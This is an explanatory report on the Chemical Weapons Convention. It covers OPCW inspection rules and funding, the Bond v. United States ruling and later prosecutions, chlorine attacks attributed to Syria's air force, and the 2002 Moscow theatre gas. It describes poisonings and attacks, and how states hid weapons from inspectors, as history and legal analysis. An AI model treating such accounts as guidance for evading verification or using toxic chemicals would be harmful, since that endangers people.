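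The category covers discrete organic chemicals. With a few exceptions, these are carbon compounds that chemists can identify individually by name and structure. Many ordinary products qualify, so the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives national officials a flowchart for deciding what to include. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because many known chemical weapons contain these elements.

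These rules are still input-based, since they depend on tonnes of output, but the output serves as a rough measure of what a plant could do. A site can make thousands of tonnes of one harmless chemical with equipment that would be useless for anything else, while a smaller, more adaptable plant stays below the threshold. But size is much easier to check than adaptability, and a company can work out from its own accounts whether it has to report. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* set a deadline of 14 December 2026 for notices of a change in inspection status from plants that would not make more than 200 tonnes that year.

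### How to divide 200 inspections

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 routine industry inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, with 130 for plants making unscheduled organic chemicals and 70 for all three Schedules combined.

Plants making unscheduled chemicals receive almost two-thirds of the visits, but states declare several thousand of them, so any one plant is unlikely to be inspected in a given year. The annex also limits each country's inspections for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites per year, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five visits a year, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, or one for every fifty. The maximum of 20 applies to countries with 340 or more sites, where each new site reduces the share that inspectors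 can visit.

Governments have long disagreed about how to divide inspections between categories of plant. Many non-aligned and developing countries want inspections to follow the order of the Schedules, because a site with a known agent or its precursors poses a more direct risk than one making a plastics additive, for example. Western governments have tended to favour more visits to plants making unscheduled chemicals, because modern equipment can switch between products. The disagreement is partly about which countries are inspected, since many countries with few scheduled chemicals have growing general chemical industries.

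If the main danger is that someone diverts a known precursor, Schedule 2 sites deserve priority, and inspectors there have enough time and access to records to find a discrepancy. But if inspectors visited only sites with listed chemicals, the OPCW would learn very little about the rest of the industry. It learns something from visits to other plants, though a one-day search for Schedule 1 chemicals is a weak test for an unlisted agent.

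The annex allowed states' proposals to influence the random selection but left the Conference to decide how. The Conference could also choose how to divide resources among the unscheduled plants.

### The challenge inspection

The negotiators provided challenge inspections for suspicions outside the lists. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), any state party can request an inspection of any facility or location, declared or not, in another state party's territory. The only permitted aim is to resolve questions about possible non-compliance.

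States should first try to clear up doubts by talking to each other, whenever possible. A government has ten days to answer a request for clarification, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can take the matter to the Executive Council. But a state may skip these steps and ask for an inspection immediately.

The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accused state nor the accuser takes part in the vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so a government cannot protect an ally by delaying a decision.

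The procedure then runs to a timetable, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

1. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
2. It has 24 hours after they arrive to accept the requested boundary of the site or propose a wider one.
3. It must bring them to the boundary within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree about where the boundary runs, they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate.
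4. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, or four and a half days.

While they wait at the boundary, the inspectors can record traffic leaving the site, examine departing vehicles under agreed limits, and take air and soil samples.

Once inspectors are inside, the state can control what they see through "managed access". It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers or let inspectors enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. It may also restrict laboratory analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, which limits an inspection meant to cover unscheduled chemicals too. But if the state withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the suspicion is unfounded, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

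No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. During the first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the 2018 attack in Douma instead of launching air strikes. The Secretariat still prepares for such a request, and the Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 included a report on its readiness, according to the OPCW.

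The rules suggest why governments hesitate to request inspections. The accusing state has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may come from spies or satellites it would rather not reveal. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may consider making it pay some of the costs. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if the evidence was somewhere else. These safeguards address the old fear of politically motivated inspections, but they also discourage honest requests.

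The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. It would deter more if states believed that another state might request one. No state has done so in almost thirty years, so the first request would probably look like a serious diplomatic attack, whatever its merits.

### The shortfall of November 2026

Even routine inspections depend on states paying their dues. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing about a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million (€83 million). *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Dallafior told staff in an email that the "largest payer" had not paid its full contribution for the year. She did not name the United States, but it has long been the biggest contributor, and two other sources confirmed that it had not paid in full.

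Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on biological and chemical weapons, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the 17 million euros it owed. By his figures, about 13.6 million euros remained unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the total shortfall. The OPCW had already used up a reserve of 8 million euros. A State Department spokesperson declined to discuss specific payments but said that the United States valued the organisation's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

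The pause in operations from 1 December was meant to give the Secretariat time to revise its plans for 2027. It also covered work partly funded by voluntary contributions, including training and deployments to Syria. Inspectors and the new authorities there had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and were preparing to destroy them. More than 100 Syrian locations may have been involved in the old government's programme, but in early 2026 the OPCW said its staff had visited only 20 since March 2025.

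Dallafior also warned the Conference that unless the overdue money arrived very soon, the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January to avoid defaulting on its obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). She did not say publicly how many industry inspections the Secretariat would cancel. States would still owe their annual declarations during any suspension, but the OPCW would have less capacity to send inspectors to check them.

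## Bond v. United States: the purpose test in a criminal court

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and are unlikely to find an individual with a grudge and a small amount of poison, so the Convention leaves such people to national police and courts. The treaty binds states rather than individuals, and Article VII requires each state party to implement its obligations in domestic law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that a state must place matching restrictions on people and organisations within its jurisdiction, and that its criminal law must also cover what its nationals do abroad.

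Article VII does not supply the wording of the offence, and many legislatures have copied the definition in Article II. Their ordinary criminal law therefore contains a test written for governments.

### Writing the test into national law

Congress passed the act implementing the convention in 1998, near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. During the debate over joining the treaty, senators had worried mainly that inspectors would steal American companies' secrets and that other countries would cheat. They attached pages of conditions to their consent, but none dealt with criminal penalties.

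The main offence, section 229 of the federal criminal code, forbids knowingly making, acquiring, possessing, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon. The text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 11B* (2011) closely follows the treaty's definition, including the condition that a chemical's type and quantity fit its permitted purpose. Congress made some changes, such as adding executions to the law enforcement purposes and exempting pepper spray carried for self-defence. A court can impose any term of years in prison, and if someone dies the penalty is life imprisonment or death.

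Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* also starts by treating all toxic chemicals as weapons and then exempts those that a person uses, or intends to use, only for permitted purposes. Quantity is a separate condition in the treaty and the American statute, but under section 2 of the British act, a court considers types and quantities when deciding which purposes the person intended. If a hobby chemist hoarded far more of a poison than his experiments could need, he would fall outside the exception in the American text, read literally, even if his purpose were innocent, while a British jury could find the amount suspicious and still believe him.

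India gave the treaty's articles the force of law by printing them in a schedule to its Act, headed *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. An Indian court therefore reads Article II unaltered, including the sentences that confine the Schedules to verification. This avoids copying errors, but Article I sets out only what "each State Party" undertakes, so the duties of individuals must come from elsewhere in the law.

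A legislature could instead punish only the misuse of scheduled chemicals. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* gives an idea of the result, because it contains both kinds of offence. Anyone who makes or uses a chemical weapon, under the treaty's full definition, faces up to life in prison. Anyone who keeps a Schedule 1 chemical without official consent faces up to one year. The Schedule 1 offence is much easier to prove, since the prosecutor needs only a laboratory result and evidence that there was no permit.

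If Kiribati had enacted only the offences based on the Schedules, a man filling canisters with chlorine to release in a crowd would not be committing a chemical weapons crime. The police would have to rely on the law of murder, assault or explosives, which might not apply until his plan was well advanced. Kiribati would also breach Article VII, which requires it to legislate against everything the treaty prohibits, whether or not the chemical is listed.

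### The case against Carol Bond

*Bond v. United States* is the best-known test of the purpose-based definition in a criminal court. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer and ordered another on Amazon. Over about seven months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water.

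Haynes called the local police repeatedly, and they eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and putting one of the chemicals in Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, reserving her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

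On appeal, Bond argued that the Constitution left crimes like hers to the states. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a private person could not raise that argument, but the Supreme Court reversed in 2011 and sent the case back. Bond then added that the exception for "peaceful purposes" should cover anything that was not warlike. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in 2012. It conceded that the statute had "striking" breadth and covered chemicals in every kitchen cupboard in America, but it felt bound by *Missouri v. Holland*. In that 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court had held that a statute carrying out a valid treaty is also valid.

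On 2 June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction. Six justices, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that section 229 did not cover what she had done. The other three would have held that Congress had no power under the treaty to punish her.

### Goldfish and plain words

Roberts started from the division of power between the federal government and the states, which prosecute most ordinary crime. The Court expects Congress to be clear when it wants to take over some of that work, and Roberts found no clear sign in section 229 that it did. In his view, the section was ambiguous because the definition was extremely broad, reading it literally would have serious consequences, and a law about chemical warfare and terrorism did not need to be read that way.

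He also relied on ordinary English. Nobody, he thought, would describe smearing an irritant on a door knob as using a chemical weapon. Whether something is a chemical weapon depends on both the chemical and the circumstances, and Bond's chemicals might be one if someone put them in a city's water supply. On the government's reading, he wrote, the statute would cover the detergent under the sink, and a parent who thought of killing the children's neglected goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

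Justice Antonin Scalia thought Bond plainly had chemical weapons under the statute, because she had toxic chemicals and no permitted purpose for them. He argued that when Congress defines a term, courts must use that definition, even if it departs from everyday speech. He accused the majority of reasoning backwards, from consequences it disliked to an ambiguity that was not in the text. In his view, the Court had made a broad statute "broad and unintelligible", which would cause trouble for anyone trying to obey it. The stain remover in the laundry room was apparently no longer a chemical weapon, but it was unclear whether it would be one if someone used it to poison a neighbourhood drinking fountain.

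Scalia has the better textual argument. It is hard to find an ambiguity in "any chemical", and the definition is meant to apply regardless of what people usually call a weapon. Roberts's household examples are also weaker than they sound. Detergent kept for washing clothes has a peaceful purpose, so it is not a chemical weapon under any reading. Even the goldfish may be a bad example. People poison rats and ants every day, and nobody suggests that this is not peaceful. Roberts did not explain why poisoning a fish should be different.

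Roberts's point about local crime is much harder to answer. He cited a Pennsylvania case in which the authorities accused a woman of dosing a man with eye drops for three years to win more of his attention. The state charged her with assault and reckless endangerment. On a literal reading of the definition, the alleged poisoning was also a use of chemical weapons, as is almost any deliberate poisoning. The definition excludes household chemicals as long as their owners mean no harm, but once they do, it makes no distinction between a cruel prank and a massacre.

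Scalia would also have freed Bond, but by holding that Congress may pass laws to help the President make treaties, not to carry out treaties already made. That would have been far more disruptive for the Convention than Roberts's reading, which removed some petty crimes from section 229 and left the rest of the statute in force. Under Scalia's approach, every prosecution under section 229 would have needed some other constitutional basis, such as Congress's power over interstate commerce, an argument the government had given up in Bond's case.

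### Did the Court narrow the treaty?

Formally, the decision did not change the scope of the Convention. Roberts wrote that the Court had "no need to interpret the scope of the Convention", and an American court could not have changed what other governments had agreed to. But he also doubted that the treaty had anything to do with Bond's conduct. The Congressional Research Service goes further in its summary, stating that the Convention does not require a criminal law broad enough to cover her.

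The treaty's text gives little support for that doubt. It bans the use of chemical weapons "under any circumstances" and sets no minimum scale. If a government agent had smeared the same chemicals on a dissident's doorknob, few states would accept that the Convention did not apply merely because the victim's only injury was a burned thumb. Article VII also requires states to prohibit individuals from doing what the treaty bars governments from doing.

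Roberts also argued, more persuasively, that because states implement the treaty "in accordance with" their own "constitutional processes", the United States could leave small poisonings to states such as Pennsylvania. This is adequate for an attack that has already happened, since every American state punishes assault, but less adequate for possession and preparation, which the treaty also prohibits and assault laws may not cover. In *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, Rietiker (2014) treats the case as one about the obligation to implement the Convention, although the justices focused mostly on American federalism.

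Roberts's comparison of chemicals is more worrying for the treaty. He observed that Bond's chemicals bore little resemblance to the deadly toxins in the Annex on Chemicals, and he asked whether an ordinary person would associate them with chemical warfare. He acknowledged that the Annex is not exhaustive, but a court that asks whether a substance resembles a famous poison comes closer to treating the lists as the definition of a chemical weapon. A newly invented agent would resemble nothing the public had heard of, so the court would have to rely on the circumstances of its use to classify it as a chemical weapon.

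Courts in other countries need not follow Roberts. *When is a Chemical Weapon Not a Chemical Weapon?*, a British journal article, notes that the treaty does not define "other peaceful purposes" and that commentators have looked for guidance to Bond's case, where her attempt to equate "peaceful" with "not warlike" failed. Roberts read the American statute narrowly mainly to protect Pennsylvania's authority over local crime, a reason that would not apply in a British court.

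### Discretion and quantity

Before the ruling, Ilya Shapiro of the libertarian Cato Institute exaggerated when he told the Wall Street Journal that prosecutors could use the law against anyone who bought something containing chemicals at a drug store. The buyer would also need a harmful purpose or an amount that did not fit an innocent purpose. A Justice Department spokesman replied that prosecutions were infrequent. Roberts counted only a handful, most of which involved terrorist plots or substances that could severely harm many people. One defendant, Hessam Ghane, had kept potassium cyanide. According to Leagle, his first trial ended with a hung jury, and a second jury convicted him in December 2010.

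Prosecutors had mostly used the broad law sensibly, but they also charged Bond, whom state authorities had been willing to charge only with a minor offence over harassing calls and letters. *Bond Defining the Limits of Federal Police Power* (Hall and Greco, 2015) describes the majority as seemingly mystified by the prosecutors' "zeal" in pursuing her. Discretion keeps the number of bad cases low, but the defendant in one still faces a charge that carries imprisonment for any term of years.

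The "types and quantities" clause is part of the law, but it could not help Bond. It is a condition on the exception for permitted purposes, and someone who intends to hurt a person has no permitted purpose, however small the quantity. The clause does protect ordinary householders, because a bottle of bleach under the sink is the right type and amount for cleaning. It also guards against stockpiles that are implausible for their claimed purpose.

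A definition broad enough to cover any toxic chemical has harsher consequences for individuals than for governments. A government caught with a small amount of poison and a bad purpose will have to answer to other governments, while a person in the same position may go to prison as a user of chemical weapons. A list would be clearer, but it would not have covered Ghane's cyanide, which is on no Schedule. Legislators could keep the broad definition and reserve the gravest offence for acts that endanger many people, leaving the rest to the ordinary criminal law.

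### Prosecutions after Bond

American appeals courts have since moved roughly in that direction, though the statute has not changed. In January 2015 the Second Circuit upheld a conviction for using and possessing a chemical weapon in a case that also involved tampering with consumer products. FindLaw's *US v. Kimber* (2015) records the court's view that section 229 covered the defendant's conduct even after *Bond*.

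Two months later the Ninth Circuit considered Todd Fries, a Tucson businessman whose case began much more like Bond's. He had vandalised a family's home, and after they moved he attacked their new one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tucson Businessman Sentenced 151 Months Unlawful Possession and Use Chemical Weapon* describes a huge white cloud containing chlorine that enveloped the neighbourhood and forced its evacuation. Justia's *United States v. Fries* (2015) reports that the judges found the case entirely different from the "purely local" crime in *Bond*. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Fries* (2015), the deciding factor was that such acts could cause suffering to many people. This test is not in Section 229, but it is workable, which suggests that Scalia was too pessimistic about judges' ability to apply the narrowed law. The test also let the judges uphold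 a man's conviction for using a chemical that is on none of the treaty's lists.

Defendants have tried the same argument under the separate American statute on biological weapons, which also exempts peaceful purposes. The defendant in Justia's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015) had attacked no one, but he had kept ricin and admitted thinking about using it in a suicide plan, to threaten a cousin or to kill his stepfather. Although these aims were private and domestic, the Sixth Circuit refused to treat the case as purely local and upheld his conviction. The Second Circuit also upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to acquire ricin. That ruling carries less weight because he had not raised the argument at trial, so the judges reviewed it only for plain error, as Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act* explains.

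Congress has not changed the core definition. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* still has the wording that the justices argued over in 2014, so someone who reads only the statute would conclude that Carol Bond had used a chemical weapon.

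## Chlorine in Syria: a common chemical on no list

In Syria the OPCW had to apply the purpose test to a government rather than a private poisoner. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up the chemicals it declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had since dropped chlorine cylinders on opposition-held towns. Chlorine is not on any Schedule, so routine declarations and plant inspections could not reveal the preparations or establish who was responsible.

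### Joining under threat

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Convention to avoid them. It acceded on 14 September, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later.

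Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* recounts that an international operation removed them from the country in 2014 for destruction. While the shipments were still leaving, people in rebel-held towns began to report chlorine attacks.

### What Syria had to declare

Nobody had asked Syria to give up its chlorine, which is on no Schedule because the world uses too much of it for inspectors to track. The rules for unscheduled chemicals do not apply to chlorine either, because they cover only carbon compounds. A Syrian plant could make or store any amount for peaceful use without reporting it to the OPCW.

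A batch of chlorine became a chemical weapon under Article II once someone intended it for an attack, and Syria then had the same duty to declare and destroy it as it had for its sarin. In its report on an attack in Douma, the OPCW (2023) states that chlorine is a toxic chemical and can be a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. But the duty depended on the chlorine's intended use, which only Syrian commanders knew and which a government planning a gas attack was unlikely to report.

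The equipment was ordinary too. The attackers used industrial gas cylinders, and in a March 2026 correction to one of its reports, the OPCW (2026) noted that such cylinders are "intended for multiple uses". The helicopters were Mi-8/17s, a transport model many countries fly. An inspector who saw the gas, the cylinders and the helicopters separately would have had no grounds for complaint until someone adapted the cylinders for dropping.

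### "Not an internationally banned toxin"

Some press coverage made chlorine's absence from the schedules sound like a gap in the ban. The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb on Town* stated that chlorine "is not an internationally banned toxin", and then that the Convention bans the use of "any chemical substance" in armed conflict. The first statement treats the ban as a list of substances, and the second is too broad, since it would cover explosives and fuel. The Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and dropping chlorine on a town serves none of the purposes it permits.

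Assad's government condemned all use of chemical weapons and denied having used any. It did not openly defend chlorine as a lawful weapon. When OPCW investigators blamed it in 2021 for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, it called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia, its ally, also mainly disputed the facts and the investigators' authority. If either government had thought chlorine's absence from the lists was a good defence, it could have used it instead of trying to show that someone had faked an attack.

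### Three investigating bodies

No state requested a challenge inspection, so the OPCW and the United Nations created new bodies to investigate. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no mandate to name the attacker.

In 2015, the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed government forces for several chlorine attacks and a sarin attack, and the Islamic State group for attacks with sulphur mustard. It closed in late 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate.

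In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties, where no country has a veto, instructed the Technical Secretariat to identify perpetrators itself. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later. The team investigates cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and where the joint body reached no conclusion.

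The team reports what it has "reasonable grounds" to believe, a standard that other international fact-finding bodies also use. It sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and passes information to a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors. It is not a court and cannot convict anyone, formally declare a state in breach, or force anyone to hand over evidence.

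Russia argues that the Conference exceeded its legal powers (*ultra vires*) and that states therefore have no duty to cooperate with the team. The Conference based its decision on its responsibility under Article VIII to oversee the treaty's implementation and review compliance. Russia's legal argument, even if correct, does not affect the question of who dropped the cylinders.

By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. The table draws on the OPCW's reports, Defence24, an extract from the first report in Al-Bab (2020), and Global Issues' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

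| Attack | Chemical | On a Schedule? | Attacker named by the team | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Yes | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | No | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Yes | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | No | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
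| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | No | Syrian air force | January 2023 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Yes | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | No | Syrian air force | January 2026 |

Chlorine was used in four of the seven attacks. The team found that the air force used sarin, then chlorine, then sarin again at Ltamenah within a week. All three attacks violated the same article of the Convention.

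### Douma, April 2018

In April 2018 government forces were retaking Douma, in Eastern Ghouta, after a five-year siege. The team concluded that between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April at least one helicopter dropped two yellow cylinders on two residential buildings. One cylinder hit a roof, ruptured and released chlorine so fast that it killed 43 people whom the team could name. Several of them had been sheltering in the basement and ran upstairs, as people in the area had learned to do in a chemical attack, but the gas was coming from the roof. The other crashed into an empty building and leaked slowly, mildly affecting the first people to arrive.

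The Syrian authorities did not let the team visit the site, and the team could not examine the cylinders. Syria had put them in storage in 2018, saying it needed them for its own investigation, the results of which it never shared. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that the cylinders had been destroyed.

The team worked instead from 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories. Flight observers had recorded five Mi-8/17 helicopters taking off that evening from Dumayr airbase, 8 to 15 minutes' flying time away. The team believed an elite unit called the Tiger Forces controlled a squadron of these helicopters there. Observers also saw five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and the team found no conclusive evidence that anyone but the Syrian air force was flying those helicopters.

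Once the team had established that a helicopter dropped the cylinders, the purpose test needed little argument, because dropping chlorine on a besieged city serves no permitted purpose such as disinfecting water. The dispute was over whether the drop had happened.

Syria and Russia claimed that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support. In one version, those staging it had spread household bleach or pesticides to imitate chlorine. The team's best evidence against this was conifer wood from the basement of one building and a bed in the other, in which laboratories found the same chemical traces of chlorine gas. The wider pattern of contamination also pointed to gas spreading from the cylinders. Anyone faking this evidence would have had to reproduce that pattern at both addresses, guess where inspectors would take samples two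 weeks later, and know how chlorine gas changes conifer wood, which scientists had not yet described in the literature. Russia did not contest that the cylinders might have contained chlorine.

In another version, armed groups killed the victims elsewhere and moved the bodies. The team replied that verified footage showed no visible wounds, and that the stiffness of bodies carried out early the next morning indicated that they had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. This evidence is weaker than the chemistry because it alone cannot rule out that the victims were gassed somewhere else that evening. But two independent models of how the gas would have spread through the building supported the witnesses' accounts of how quickly people fell ill.

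Russia's best technical objection was that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, whereas the team believed that the helicopter at Douma had flown below 1,000 metres. In its Ltamenah investigation, the team had itself suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger. The team replied that the Ltamenah flight was in daylight and the Douma flight after sunset, and that these helicopters could operate at the lower height. This shows only that such a flight was possible. The case that it took place depends on the damage to the cylinders and buildings, and on the people who saw helicopters overhead. Official flight records might have settled the matter, but neither government supplied any when the team asked.

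The team could not establish whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders, or who gave the order. At least two sources described senior officers arranging chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate their account and did not rely on it.

### Kafr Zeita, October 2016

The team had more physical evidence for an attack that took place 18 months before Douma. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital in Kafr Zeita and released chlorine, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. The OPCW (2026) again attributed the attack to a Syrian helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces. This time the OPCW had kept the cylinder on its premises since April 2017, so laboratories could examine the corrosion inside it, its paint and the remains of its brass valve for signs of chlorine.

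Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the team full access to the country and handed over documents. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but the OPCW had collected the cylinder years before the change of power.

Russia has not changed its position. About a year after Assad's fall, its representative told the Security Council that the OPCW had fabricated evidence and relied on "mock witnesses", according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, Syria's new representative promised to cooperate with the OPCW and called for those responsible to face justice.

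The Kafr Zeita investigation also shows how slowly a ban on purposes can work when inspectors have no list to help them. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on the attack in January 2022, more than five years after it happened, and the team named the attacker four years later.

### The weapons Syria hid

Syria's sarin programme involved a separate failure. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and inspectors knew what to look for, but the government concealed part of what it had. It declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others later came under suspicion. In 2023 the OPCW still could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete. By Defence24's count, inspectors have resolved 7 of 26 questions about the declaration, and the other 19 may involve substantial quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

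The change of government let inspectors into places that Assad had closed to them. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as materials for producing sarin. Syrian officials counted 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used in Eastern Ghouta in 2013 (Karabacak and Demir, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). In June, Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The newly reported items included a precursor for nerve agents, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026).

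On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. States parties had suspended them in 2021, the first time any member had received this penalty, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension followed findings about both sarin and chlorine, so states parties penalized Syria over the unlisted chemical as well as the listed one. TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that 67 states co-sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus, so Russia did not block it.

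In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen Syria destroy since 2014. Defence24 points out that the bombs were empty, though under Article II they were still chemical weapons. In early November an OPCW team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from Syria's state news agency, SANA.

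Access for inspectors and honest declarations can remedy the concealment of sarin, and began to in 2026, but they would have done much less about chlorine. If Assad's government had surrendered all its chemical bombs and listed chemicals in 2014, its air force could still have taken chlorine from civilian stocks and adapted ordinary cylinders to carry it. Unless another government's intelligence had uncovered the plan, the OPCW could have investigated only after an attack.

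### Allegations in Sudan

Britain has raised allegations of chemical weapons use in another civil war, in Sudan. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, said Britain was particularly concerned by reports from the country. In November Britain told the Conference that some reports suggested "more systematic use". Both times it called on Sudan to complete a national investigation and share the findings with the OPCW.

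These remain allegations. Britain named no chemical, place or attacker, and the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* described the danger only as what would follow "if substantiated". A national investigation could clarify what happened, but its value depends on the government's willingness to publish unwelcome findings. Assad's government also said it was investigating Douma, but the OPCW never saw the results.

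## Gas for law enforcement: the Moscow theatre and Ukraine

Law enforcement is one of the purposes for which the Convention permits toxic chemicals, and the only one that lets a government deliberately use them on people against their will. The argument over the limits of the law enforcement purpose became urgent in October 2002, when Russian security forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre with a gas that killed well over a hundred of the hostages.

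### What the treaty leaves open

Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", so police may fire tear gas at rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to fire it at enemy troops. Each state must tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control and report any change within 30 days, but it need not declare the quantities.

The treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare". Its phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, but the treaty does not specify how much wider. Police could not use sarin, because the treaty restricts Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. But it does not specify whether they may use unscheduled drugs, many of which, such as sedatives, anaesthetics and opioid painkillers, are far stronger than tear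 gas.

The Scientific Advisory Board found in 2014 that only 17 of 59 chemicals declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition of one, according to the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021).

### The siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants seized a theatre in Moscow's Dubrovka district during a musical and took more than 800 people hostage. They placed explosives in the auditorium and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. Before dawn on 26 October, security forces released an aerosol through the ventilation system. Special forces then stormed the building and killed the militants, many of whom were unconscious.

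About 130 hostages died, roughly one in seven, almost all from the gas or from what happened to them afterwards. A survivors' organisation puts the number higher. The authorities had not told the doctors outside what the gas was, and there were too few ambulances and too little equipment for so many unconscious people. Rescuers laid some of them on their backs, a position in which they could choke.

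Four days later, Russia's health minister said the gas was based on derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid that hospitals use in anaesthesia. He maintained that it could not in itself be called lethal and blamed the deaths on the hostages' weakened condition after three days of captivity. The government never published the exact composition. In 2012, British government chemists reported finding two opioids from the fentanyl family in survivors' clothing and urine. This broadly supported the minister's account of what the gas was, but it could not show whether Russia had broken the Convention, because having such drugs is lawful and the dispute was about using them in this way.

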